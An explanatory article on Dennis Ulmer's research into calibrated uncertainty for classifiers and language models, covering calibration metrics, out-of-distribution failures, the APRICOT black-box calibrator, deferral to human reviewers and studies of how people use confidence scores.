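# Dennis Ulmer's case for calibrated uncertainty in language models

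## What calibration means, and Ulmer's early work on classifiers, 2020 to 2022

Dennis Ulmer, a researcher in natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language), argues that a language model should show how likely it is to be wrong. Ulmer thinks people can trust the model only if those signals are reliable.

Ulmer studied computational linguistics in Heidelberg and artificial intelligence in Amsterdam, then did a doctorate at the IT University of Copenhagen under Christian Hardmeier and Jes Frellsen. Ulmer defended the thesis in September 2024 and has worked with Ivan Titov as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam since that November.

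Ulmer's argument about language models grew out of work on classifiers, which are simpler programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "noun" and "verb", or "will survive" and "will die". A classifier doesn't write sentences, and its answer is either right or wrong, so it is well suited to testing whether a machine's confidence is reliable.

### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In his doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), Ulmer treats the highest of these probabilities as the classifier's confidence score. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

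The usual measure of a mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of them are right. Accuracy in the first group is 42/60, or 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. Accuracy in the second is 24/40, or 0.6, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

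A second model could give the same 100 answers but attach a confidence of 0.66 to every one. Since 66 of the answers are right, its ECE would be 0, a perfect score. Yet its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

The problem shows up in a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The first model scores about 0.55, which is low, but its confidence carries a little information about which answers are right. To sort good answers from bad, confidence needs to be calibrated and also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a single figure for either property can mislead.

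Ulmer lists other weaknesses of ECE in the thesis. The result depends on how many groups the researcher chooses, and it can be distorted when the answers fall unevenly across them. There is also reason to expect poor calibration, because standard training pushes up the probability of the correct class without separately rewarding a match between that probability and the model's accuracy. In practice, neural networks tend to be overconfident.

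### Two sources of uncertainty

A low confidence score can have two different causes. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) illustrate them in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* with the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli, who described *canali* on Mars in 1877. The word can mean either canals or natural channels. Translators wrote "canals", and the idea of Martian irrigation entered popular culture.

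Without further context, *canali* has two valid translations, so a system is right to split its probability between them. This is data uncertainty (also called "aleatoric"). The ambiguity lies in the input, and more examples of the same kind will not remove it. A system may also be unsure because its training texts contained too few uses of the word. This is model uncertainty (also called "epistemic"), and more data usually reduces it.

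One common way to separate the two is to run several versions of a network and compare their predictions. If two networks each give "canals" a probability of 0.5, their average is 0.5, and because they agree, all of the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each prediction is nearly certain, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between them. Mutual information measures this disagreement as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits in the first case and about 0.92 in the second.

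A model's uncertainty should be high on an out-of-distribution input, which is unlike its training data. Ulmer's early experiments mostly tested whether it is. They use AUROC in a second sense, to mean the chance that a random out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one.

### Unfamiliar patients

The first of these studies came from Pacmed, an Amsterdam company that works on medical data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) worried that a hospital that had trained a model before COVID-19 would soon apply it to patients whose combinations of symptoms did not appear in the training records. The model's predictions for those patients should have been less certain.

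The team used two public collections of American intensive-care records. After filtering, MIMIC-III held 21,139 stays by 18,094 patients at a Boston hospital, and eICU held 38,072 stays from many hospitals. About 13% of the stays ended in death. The team computed 588 features per stay from 14 measurements taken over the first 48 hours, such as heart rate and blood pH, and trained models to predict death in hospital. Most of the models did this well. A plain neural network reached an AUROC of 0.847 on MIMIC-III, which here measures how well the model ranked patients who died above those who survived.

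The team then tested the models on several kinds of unfamiliar data. In the corruption test, they picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated this for 100 features. A sensible uncertainty score should rise as the values become more extreme. For most models, however, detection got worse as the factor grew, until it was well below chance because the models gave the corrupted records lower uncertainty scores than the real ones.

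A more realistic test removed a group of patients from the training data and brought it back afterwards. The groups included newborns, patients of one sex or ethnicity, emergency admissions, and people with diagnoses such as epilepsy. Only the newborns stood out, and almost 70% of their features differed significantly from those of other patients. For every other group in the Boston data, all the methods failed. Two simple models built to recognize unusual records directly also failed, though less badly.

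Ulmer and colleagues base their warning on the emergency admissions. Uncertainty scores identified these patients barely better than chance, while most models' mortality predictions for them fell to an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.75. A hospital would receive worse predictions without any sign that they were worse, and might treat several patients before anyone noticed. However, emergency admissions made up about 87% of the stays, so the models learned from only the remaining 13%, and some of the decline may reflect a shortage of training data more than how much the patients differed.

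A model can fail to detect a shift and still predict well. When the team trained on one collection and tested on the other, most uncertainty scores again failed to detect the change of source, at least in one direction, but the models still predicted mortality well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the plain network in both directions. Missing a shift is dangerous when the predictions are also poor, and the uncertainty score was supposed to identify those cases.

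### Why certainty can grow far from the data

Noise alone would not explain a score that is worse than guessing, so the corruption result needed another explanation. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) gave one in *Know Your Limits*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Their explanation is a proof about networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

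For any input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each class score is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula for the scores, and some of these regions extend to infinity.

If a single feature of an input keeps increasing, the input moves in a straight line from region to region. There are finitely many regions, and their shape prevents a straight path from returning to one it has left, so the input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so if the rates differ, the gaps grow without limit and the probability of one class approaches 1.

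A toy case with one feature x shows how fast this happens. Let the score be x for class A and −x for class B, a gap of 2x. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. The implied chance of error drops from about one in eight to one in 22,000. It would drop just as far if no training example had a value of x above 2, because the formula doesn't account for how much data the network has seen nearby.

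So a single network's confidence in one class tends to 1. This part of the paper adapts a 2019 result by Matthias Hein and colleagues, who had scaled all the features at once. The main theorem extends the analysis to groups of networks and to four common measures of uncertainty, including mutual information. Its conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that uncertainty settles at a fixed level, which need not be low. Two networks can reach full confidence in opposite answers, and their average then stays at 0.5 however far the input moves. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level depends on disagreement within the group. The theorem therefore explains why uncertainty stops responding to distance, but it does not prove that every ensemble must miss unfamiliar inputs.

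Their plots of a small artificial dataset fit this reading. A single network's confidence was constant across wide open areas. The effect was much weaker for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training keeps its members different from one another. The same type of ensemble had been one of the few exceptions in the hospital corruption test.

The proof requires that the feature be a real number that can grow without limit, and that in the final region every feature have some effect on every class score (no zeros among the weights of the linear formula). The result for a single network also requires that the feature being scaled have a different weight for each class. Ulmer and Cinà expect exceptions to be rare; in one of their plots, about 6% of the points broke the condition on zeros. Multiplying a blood measurement by 10,000 is close to what the theorem describes. The theorem does not directly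 apply to the patient groups, because it concerns extreme values and those people had mostly ordinary values in unusual combinations.

It applies even less directly to large language models. Their input is text, a sequence of discrete symbols that can't be multiplied by 10,000, and the paper leaves discrete features for later work. Many language models also replace ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, for which the paper leaves the question open. Only experiments could settle whether a language model becomes overconfident on unfamiliar text.

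### Three languages, and the effect of more data

Ulmer and colleagues turned to language in their 2022 study. Its introduction describes confidence estimates as a way "to instill trust in end users and avert harm", an early form of the argument that the thesis later develops. Because no users took part in the experiments, the team could test only whether the estimates deserved trust.

They compared eight models. Five were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order, which the team trained from scratch. The other three built on BERT, a model that is first trained on a large body of general text (pre-training) and then trained further on a specific task (fine-tuning). Each language had its own task and a test set of unfamiliar material.

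| Language | Task | Training sizes (sentences or commands) | Unfamiliar test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Recognizing what a voice command asks for | 10,000 / 12,500 / 15,000 | 1,000 commands outside the known categories |
| Danish | Finding names in news text | 1,000 / 2,000 / 4,000 | 109 tweets |
| Finnish | Labelling parts of speech | 5,000 / 7,500 / 10,000 | 2,122 sentences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

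Uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar text much better for some languages and models than for others. In English, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, and an ensemble of LSTMs scored highest. In Danish, the BERT models all reached 0.86, while the LSTMs stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. In Finnish, no score exceeded 0.67. No single measure of uncertainty was consistently best.

The English results also show that a model can achieve reliability by being vague. For each command, the team collected the most likely categories until their probabilities added up to 95%. With a plain LSTM, the set always contained the right category, but only because it held 144 categories on average. Sets from a BERT variant called DDU averaged fewer than 1.5 categories and contained the right one 82% of the time, well short of 95%.

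The team also tested whether the models were more uncertain about the words they got more wrong. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings by uncertainty and by error agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On Danish news, which was familiar text, the DDU model scored 0.56 and the plain LSTM 0.50. On the unfamiliar tweets, the DDU model dropped to 0.25, while the LSTM fell only to 0.47.

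When Ulmer and colleagues followed the Danish models through training and tested them on the tweets, the models trained on the least data showed the highest correlations between uncertainty and error. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference. The team speculates that fine-tuning makes a pre-trained model gradually lose features that would have raised its uncertainty, but they did not test the idea.

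With more data, the Danish BERT models got better at telling tweets from news, but their uncertainty became less closely linked to their errors within the tweets. So a model can become better at flagging a text as unusual but worse at indicating which parts of it to doubt. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. In Finnish, the DDU model's correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.26 on unfamiliar text, which was still higher than that of any LSTM, and the English test set lacked the correct labels needed for the comparison. The striking reversal in Danish therefore rests mainly on 109 tweets and on a task that no model did well. The best score for finding Danish names in the news was 0.33 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight.

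In the individual sentences examined, most of the models' total uncertainty appeared to be data uncertainty. Disagreement between versions of a model, which should indicate unfamiliar input, was generally small.

Ulmer's work in these years added a condition to the argument for calibrated uncertainty, which is that a good calibration score on familiar data is not enough to justify relying on a model's confidence elsewhere. People most need a warning when an input is unlike the training data, because the accuracy the model showed in testing may no longer hold, but standard uncertainty estimates can fail on those same inputs. In all three studies, Ulmer could read the classifier's probabilities directly. That is often impossible with closed commercial models, for which Ulmer and others later built a method called APRICOT.

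## Generated text and black-box models, 2023 to 2024

The classifiers in Ulmer's early studies chose from a fixed list, so every possible answer had its own probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can produce an unlimited number of texts. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), a survey Ulmer co-wrote, explains how this changes what confidence means.

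### One meaning, many wordings

They treat uncertainty as the state of an agent, human or machine, that has limited knowledge of the world. To represent that state, the agent needs a set of possible worlds and a way to rank claims about them by plausibility, usually with probabilities. A roll of a die has six possible worlds. For a program that answers questions, each world is a possible reply, and a claim such as "the answer is Joe Biden" covers all the replies with that meaning, which nobody can list in full.

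Users of a language model care about the meaning of an answer, but the model assigns a separate probability to each way of wording it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives a probability of 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris", 0.2 to "The capital is Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, although the three correct wordings add up to 0.9. To find that total, a researcher has to sample many answers and recognize which are paraphrases.

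Length distorts the figures further. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35 and twenty give 0.12, even though the probability per token is the same. Researchers can correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases, but this does not separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about how to phrase it.

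Answers with different meanings can also be equally good. Baan and colleagues divide a speaker's task into interpreting the input, deciding what to convey and choosing the words, and people can differ at each step. "The fish is ready to eat" has two readings. People who understand the question "Should we have guns at home?" the same way may still disagree about the answer. A model that spreads its probability over many replies may therefore be matching the variety among people, and low confidence in any one reply need not mean the reply is bad.

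Because of this variety, the survey questions the strict division into data uncertainty and model uncertainty. It argues that the division conflates where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. Clearer instructions to the people who write the example answers can make those answers more alike, which reduces data uncertainty, supposedly the irreducible kind. A developer who keeps one set of parameters and never represents any doubt about them cannot reduce model uncertainty. The survey prefers to name each source and ask what could be done about it. An ambiguous question calls for a clarifying question and an unfamiliar one for declining to answer, but a single confidence score does not distinguish between these cases.

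Training several versions of a model with billions of parameters to compare them is also usually too expensive, and even running one model repeatedly multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

### Sets of next tokens

Conformal prediction needs only one model. It outputs a set of candidates and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right one. The standard method takes held-out examples, records how much probability the model's top candidates must add up to before they include the right one, and picks a cutoff high enough for, say, 90% of the examples. The guarantee requires the held-out and new examples to be interchangeable, which fails for text because each token depends on the earlier ones. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, therefore compute a new cutoff for every token. They store the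 model's internal state at each position in the held-out texts, along with the total probability needed there. During generation, they find the 100 stored states most similar to the current one and weight the closest ones most heavily. If the right token tended to be far down the model's ranking in similar contexts, the cutoff rises and the set grows.

With a target of 90%, the sets contained the right next token 83% to 91% of the time in translation from German and Japanese, and 94% to 97% of the time in general English text. An earlier conformal method covered more than 99% in translation, but only by including at least 94% of the vocabulary on average, compared with 16% to 38% for the new sets. However, with the smaller translation model on German, one version covered 83% overall but only 60% in the worst group of similarly sized sets. Even a method that achieved exactly 90% could succeed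 on every easy input and fail on the hardest tenth, so users could not rely on the guarantee for a particular input. Ulmer and colleagues warn that it could create "a false sense of security". The guarantee also weakens as the stored contexts differ more from the current one, and they could not calculate by how much.

### The black-box problem

The conformal method needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell online access to a model usually keep private. Some also withhold the token probabilities, as Ulmer points out in the thesis, leaving customers with only the input and output text.

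In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that works without token probabilities. OpenAI had recently made these available for GPT-3.5, but they argued that the method was still needed because most providers did not offer them and OpenAI could withdraw them for security reasons. A text's probability is also not always a good guide to whether it is correct.

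A customer can ask the model for a confidence figure, but models sometimes don't give one, and the figures they do give vary little. The customer can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, but must pay for every extra answer. The new method, APRICOT ("auxiliary prediction of confidence targets"), instead trains a second, much smaller model to estimate how likely the first is to be right.

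### How APRICOT works

Training started with about 12,000 questions whose answers were known. Ulmer and colleagues put them to the target model, the one whose confidence they wanted to estimate. A program marked each response correct if it contained the reference answer word for word or shared enough of its wording. This test is rough, since a response that names several candidates could pass.

Training the small model also requires a target confidence for each answer. The ECE groups answers by confidence, which a black-box model does not provide, so APRICOT groups similar questions instead. One program turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and another groups the questions whose lists are close together. One group consisted of three questions about fluid ounces in an imperial pint. The target model's accuracy within a group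 becomes the target confidence for every answer in it.

If a group holds 20 questions about rivers and the target model gets 13 right, the confidence target is 13/20, or 0.65, for all 20 answers, including the seven wrong ones. A small model, called the calibrator, reads a question with its answer and predicts a number, and training penalizes the squared distance from the confidence target. A prediction of 0.90 gives a penalty of (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625, while 0.70 gives 0.0025. After training, the calibrator can score answers to new questions. The target model stays unchanged and answers each question only once.

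Although right and wrong answers in a group share a target, the targets still carried a good deal of information about individual answers, not only about which questions are hard. Most groups were small, often with three questions. In a group of three, one answer changes the target by a third, compared with 0.05 in a group of 20.

### The results in 2024

Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT on GPT-3.5 and on Vicuna v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The models answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA from memory, and questions from CoQA about a passage they could read. Vicuna got 58% right on TriviaQA and 44% on CoQA, and GPT-3.5 got 85% and 55%. Both models are now long out of date, so the scores show how the methods compared at the time.

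The simplest comparison method used the probability of the answer's text, corrected for length. A second, Platt scaling, adjusted that probability with a curve fitted to other answers. For the remaining methods, the team asked the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. They also tried each method with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. A variant of APRICOT skipped the grouping and learned from right-or-wrong labels.

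Each cell below gives the ECE (lower is better) and then the AUROC (higher is better).

| Method | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.70 |
| Text probability, chain of thought | 0.04 / 0.70 | 0.04 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.01 / 0.52 |
| Platt scaling | 0.08 / 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.69 | 0.03 / 0.70 |
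| Platt scaling, chain of thought | 0.12 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.61 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.52 |
| Stated in words | 0.02 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.48 | 0.07 / 0.61 | 0.07 / 0.52 |
| Stated in words, chain of thought | 0.01 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.54 |
| Stated percentage, chain of thought | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.06 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.09 / 0.49 |
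| APRICOT, right-or-wrong labels | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.16 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.81 |
| APRICOT, grouped questions | 0.09 / 0.83 | 0.04 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 0.72 | 0.02 / 0.81 |

APRICOT with grouped questions had the best AUROC in every column, level with the ungrouped variant on CoQA. The lead was large on CoQA and small for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where 0.72 against 0.69 is hardly more than the standard error of 0.02 on each score. (Two Vicuna figures on TriviaQA, 0.70 and 0.79, may have been swapped between the Platt rows, because Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.)

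Other methods often scored better on ECE, but some of their low figures are not good evidence of calibration. Vicuna gave a usable verbal rating for only 19% of the TriviaQA questions, or 25% with chain of thought. The near-zero ECEs for these ratings also conflict with their Brier scores, which were between 0.38 and 0.45. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it cannot exceed 0.25 when confidence is perfectly calibrated.

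On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an excellent ECE of 0.01, but they were a weak guide to which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.63. Attaching 85% to every answer would have given an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, which is the same Brier score GPT-3.5 received. GPT-3.5 probably gave nearly the same high figure each time, and the dataset was easy enough for that figure to be about right. On CoQA its accuracy fell to 55% and its ECE rose to 0.25, as expected if the stated figures had stayed near 80%.

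### What the calibrator learned from

To find out which part of the text mattered, the team trained calibrators on different inputs. For Vicuna on TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.74 with the question alone and 0.83 with the answer added. On CoQA, adding the answer raised it from 0.70 to 0.82 for Vicuna and from 0.72 to 0.82 for GPT-3.5. But for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. There the calibrator had mostly learned which questions GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, and this was enough to match or slightly beat every rival method.

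Ulmer and colleagues' figures do not support their claim of a further gain from giving the calibrator the target model's chain-of-thought text. With that text, Vicuna's AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.82 to 0.74 on CoQA. GPT-3.5's stayed at 0.72 on TriviaQA and dropped from 0.82 to 0.72 on CoQA. The only improvements were small reductions in ECE, such as from 0.09 to 0.07 for Vicuna on TriviaQA. Adding GPT-3.5's stated confidence helped more, halving its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.06 to 0.03 without changing its AUROC.

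### Limits, and tests on newer models

The calibrator is itself a neural network, so it may fail on new kinds of input, as Ulmer's earlier classifiers did. In the 2024 experiments, Ulmer and his coauthors trained and tested each calibrator on the same dataset, so they could not measure this risk. They advise checking the calibrator separately for sensitive uses, and suggest that a system could withhold an answer instead of showing it with a low score.

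APRICOT also needs answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. That works for trivia, but a summary or a translation can be good in some respects and bad in others, and many versions may be acceptable. The method therefore leaves open much of the problem that the 2023 survey described.

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested APRICOT more widely in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, using 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, four question-answering datasets and four prompt styles. Their own method, Calib, came first most often and stated percentages least often, but no method came first everywhere.

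Calib also trains a small model to read questions and answers, but it learns from right-or-wrong labels and does not group the questions. Its success supports APRICOT's central idea but raises doubts about whether grouping is needed. Grouping had clearly improved ECE in the 2024 experiments, but the ungrouped variant gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which can distort probabilities and may account for part of the difference. The 2025 comparison also has weaknesses. Xia and colleagues used at most 2,000 training questions per dataset, which left APRICOT fewer similar questions to group, and a count of wins does not show how large the margins were.

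APRICOT's ECE stayed fairly steady whether the target model's accuracy was high or low, an advantage that matters for trust. The ECE of stated percentages and of text probabilities fell as accuracy rose, as expected if those scores stay high however hard the questions are.

More recent evidence favours sampling several answers to the same question. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, Deg and EigV had the best average ranks on the Qwen3 and Llama models. Both are text-only methods that sample several answers and measure how similar they are. That part of the study covered 16 methods but not APRICOT, so it does not show whether a trained calibrator would do better.

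The top-ranked methods did not work on every task either. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Deg had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 on school mathematics problems and 0.48 on programming tasks, which is about the same as guessing. Stated confidence scored 0.73, 0.59 and 0.66 on the same three tasks. It scored only 0.58 on TriviaQA with the 1.7-billion-parameter version, so the poor results for stated confidence in 2024 may not carry over to more capable models.

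## The 2024 thesis: trust, human oversight and four objections

Methods such as APRICOT attach a confidence score to each answer. In the thesis, Ulmer also explains why people need such scores. The argument runs through several chapters and has four steps:

1. People bear the results of automated decisions, even when a machine has done much of the deciding.
2. They can follow how a small decision tree reaches its result, but a neural network is usually too large for that.
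3. Their trust in a neural network must therefore rest on how it behaves.
4. Reliable confidence scores show people how much weight to give an output, when to ignore it and when to call in a person.

The third step draws on a 2021 paper by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, who distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding how a system decides, from extrinsic trust, which comes from observing its behaviour. They call an AI system trustworthy if it can keep to a specific "contract", an explicit promise about a property such as robustness or fairness. Ulmer suggests that a developer could make such a promise by publishing a model's calibration on named datasets. The promise would cover only those datasets, though, and the confidence of Ulmer's own classifiers had often been unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

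In the fourth step, Ulmer cautiously describes confidence scores as one tool for building extrinsic trust, alongside consistently good performance. The scores matter most when users can't tell which of a system's answers are wrong.

Health care is one of the main examples. A program might read patients' messages for signs of mental illness, or decide whom a clinic should see first when resources are short. Staff can review the cases it flags as uncertain, but if it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, they waste resources and lose trust in it, and in the worst case an urgent patient goes untreated.

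The last chapter opens with a court case. In May 2023 a federal judge in New York wrote that lawyers suing the airline Avianca had cited six apparently bogus decisions. The lawyers had found them with ChatGPT. According to one lawyer's affidavit, they tried to verify the decisions by asking ChatGPT questions such as "Is varghese a real case", and the answer was yes. Researchers call such plausible but false output a hallucination. A low confidence score might have warned the lawyers, but a search of a legal database would have too. Ulmer notes that many people mistake chatbots for search engines, which a confidence score alone would not correct.

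### When to call in a person

Deferral means passing a case to a person when the model's confidence is too low. The thesis recommends deferral but doesn't calculate when it is worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose an error costs a clinic $100, and a review by a person who is always right costs $10. If an answer has a chance p of being right, leaving it unreviewed costs $100 × (1 − p) on average. This is more than $10 when p is below 0.9, so if the model's confidence equals p, the clinic should defer every case with a confidence below 0.9.

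Suppose the model gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.95, but only 75% of them are right. The clinic expects to lose 5 per case, so it skips the review. It actually loses an average of 25 per case, when a review would have cost 10. Underconfidence wastes money too. If answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right 97% of the time, the clinic pays 10 to avoid an average loss of 3.

But the clinic could also get these decisions right with uncalibrated scores. It might learn from past cases that answers scored 0.95 were right 75% of the time and answers scored 0.99 were right 96% of the time, and then review everything below 0.97. This requires only scores that rank the cases well and enough past cases to choose a cutoff.

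Calibrated scores are more convenient when costs change. If the price of a review rises to 20, a clinic with calibrated scores can lower its cutoff to 0.8 immediately, while one with uncalibrated scores has to use its records to find a new cutoff. A developer can also give the same calibrated scores to customers whose costs differ.

The cutoff of 0.97 works only while new cases resemble the old ones. If different patients arrive and answers scored 0.99 are now right only 80% of the time, the clinic still skips the review and loses 20 per case instead of 4. But scores calibrated on the old patients can fail the same way.

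### What people do with confidence scores

The clinic example also assumes that people act on the scores and that the reviewer does better than the model. Ulmer cites four experiments relevant to these assumptions. In one, a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, people were more accurate when a language model communicated its uncertainty. The results of the other three are less straightforward.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated.

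Participants who didn't see the model's confidence scores chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores chose it more often when its confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not improve. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model did better at every level of confidence, including the lowest. Leaving its least confident cases to people could therefore do little to improve accuracy, because people struggled with the same cases. Zhang and colleagues expect more benefit where people and models know different things. But when they gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the marital status of the person in each case, it made no significant difference.

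Another experiment found that overstated confidence can improve decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer two-choice questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice, which stood in for an AI's, was the average answer of earlier participants. It was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

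People revised their answers only about half the time. The team used these data to learn a formula that adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's final answers. It never changed which answer the advice favoured, but it made even near toss-ups look fairly certain. The team then recruited 50 new people for each of four tasks and showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. Inflated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the team repeated the experiment with British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and by 1.7 on recognizing American cities.

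The advice on those two tasks was right about 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 64% and 71% for people working alone, so participants gained by following it more. Inflating the advice's confidence could do harm if the advice were worse than people's own judgment. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. They never told participants which answers were right, so participants could not discover that the confidence was inflated.

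Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, did give people that feedback. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated system's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome. For one group, questions 11 to 15 all had wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70%. Afterwards, this group bet 5 cents on average, got 78% of its bets right and earned 4.0 cents per question. The control group bet 7 cents on average, got 89% right and earned 5.2 cents. Right answers with low confidence reduced bets less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents.

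The experiment is better evidence for consistent scores than for strictly calibrated ones. On the ordinary questions, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call calibrated, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. An answer with a confidence of 60% was therefore always right, whereas strict calibration would require such answers to be right 60% of the time. Participants learned this pattern and lost trust when the scores stopped following it. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no conflict with the 2022 results, because the earlier experiment did not follow trust over time.

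People can also make too little use of good advice. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, and adding explanations did not help. This suggests that telling people a system's overall accuracy is not enough, though the experiment did not test confidence scores for individual answers.

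### Four objections

At the end of the thesis, Ulmer answers four objections to work on uncertainty. One is that the best models are already good enough. Ulmer replies that people can make endless kinds of requests, and that a model's behaviour is hard to predict when a request is unlike its training data. More data would help, but it is expensive, good text may be running out, and many languages have little text.

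Models have become far more capable since 2024, which strengthens the objection for routine work. In the clinic example, a model that is right 99% of the time causes an average loss of only 1 per case without any review, and knowing exactly which answers were wrong would save just 0.9. But if an error costs 10,000, the average loss rises to 100 per case, and the clinic should review any answer with a confidence below 0.999.

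Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist even in state-of-the-art systems. In the study *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong. Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, so this figure is not an error rate for everyday use.

Another objection is that confidence will become reliable by itself as models and their training data grow. Ulmer accepts that some evidence supports this, but suspects that larger models mainly get better at the most common kinds of input. The confidence models state in words or percentages also remained clustered at a few values.

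Later evidence is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used 20 datasets to test whether leading models decline to answer when they should, and found no general improvement with scale. More accurate models did better on mathematics problems with missing information but worse on questions about events after their training data ended. This is only indirect evidence about calibration, because a model could give well-calibrated confidence scores and still answer every question.

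Ulmer also doubts the related hope that smarter models will learn to admit when they don't know. If the original training data contained such admissions, a model would learn to give them in response to certain requests instead of learning to solve the task. If developers trained the model to make them later, they would need to know when an admission was appropriate, and Ulmer thinks it infeasible to check answers on a large enough scale. Models might then learn to admit ignorance on common requests, although such admissions matter most on rare ones.

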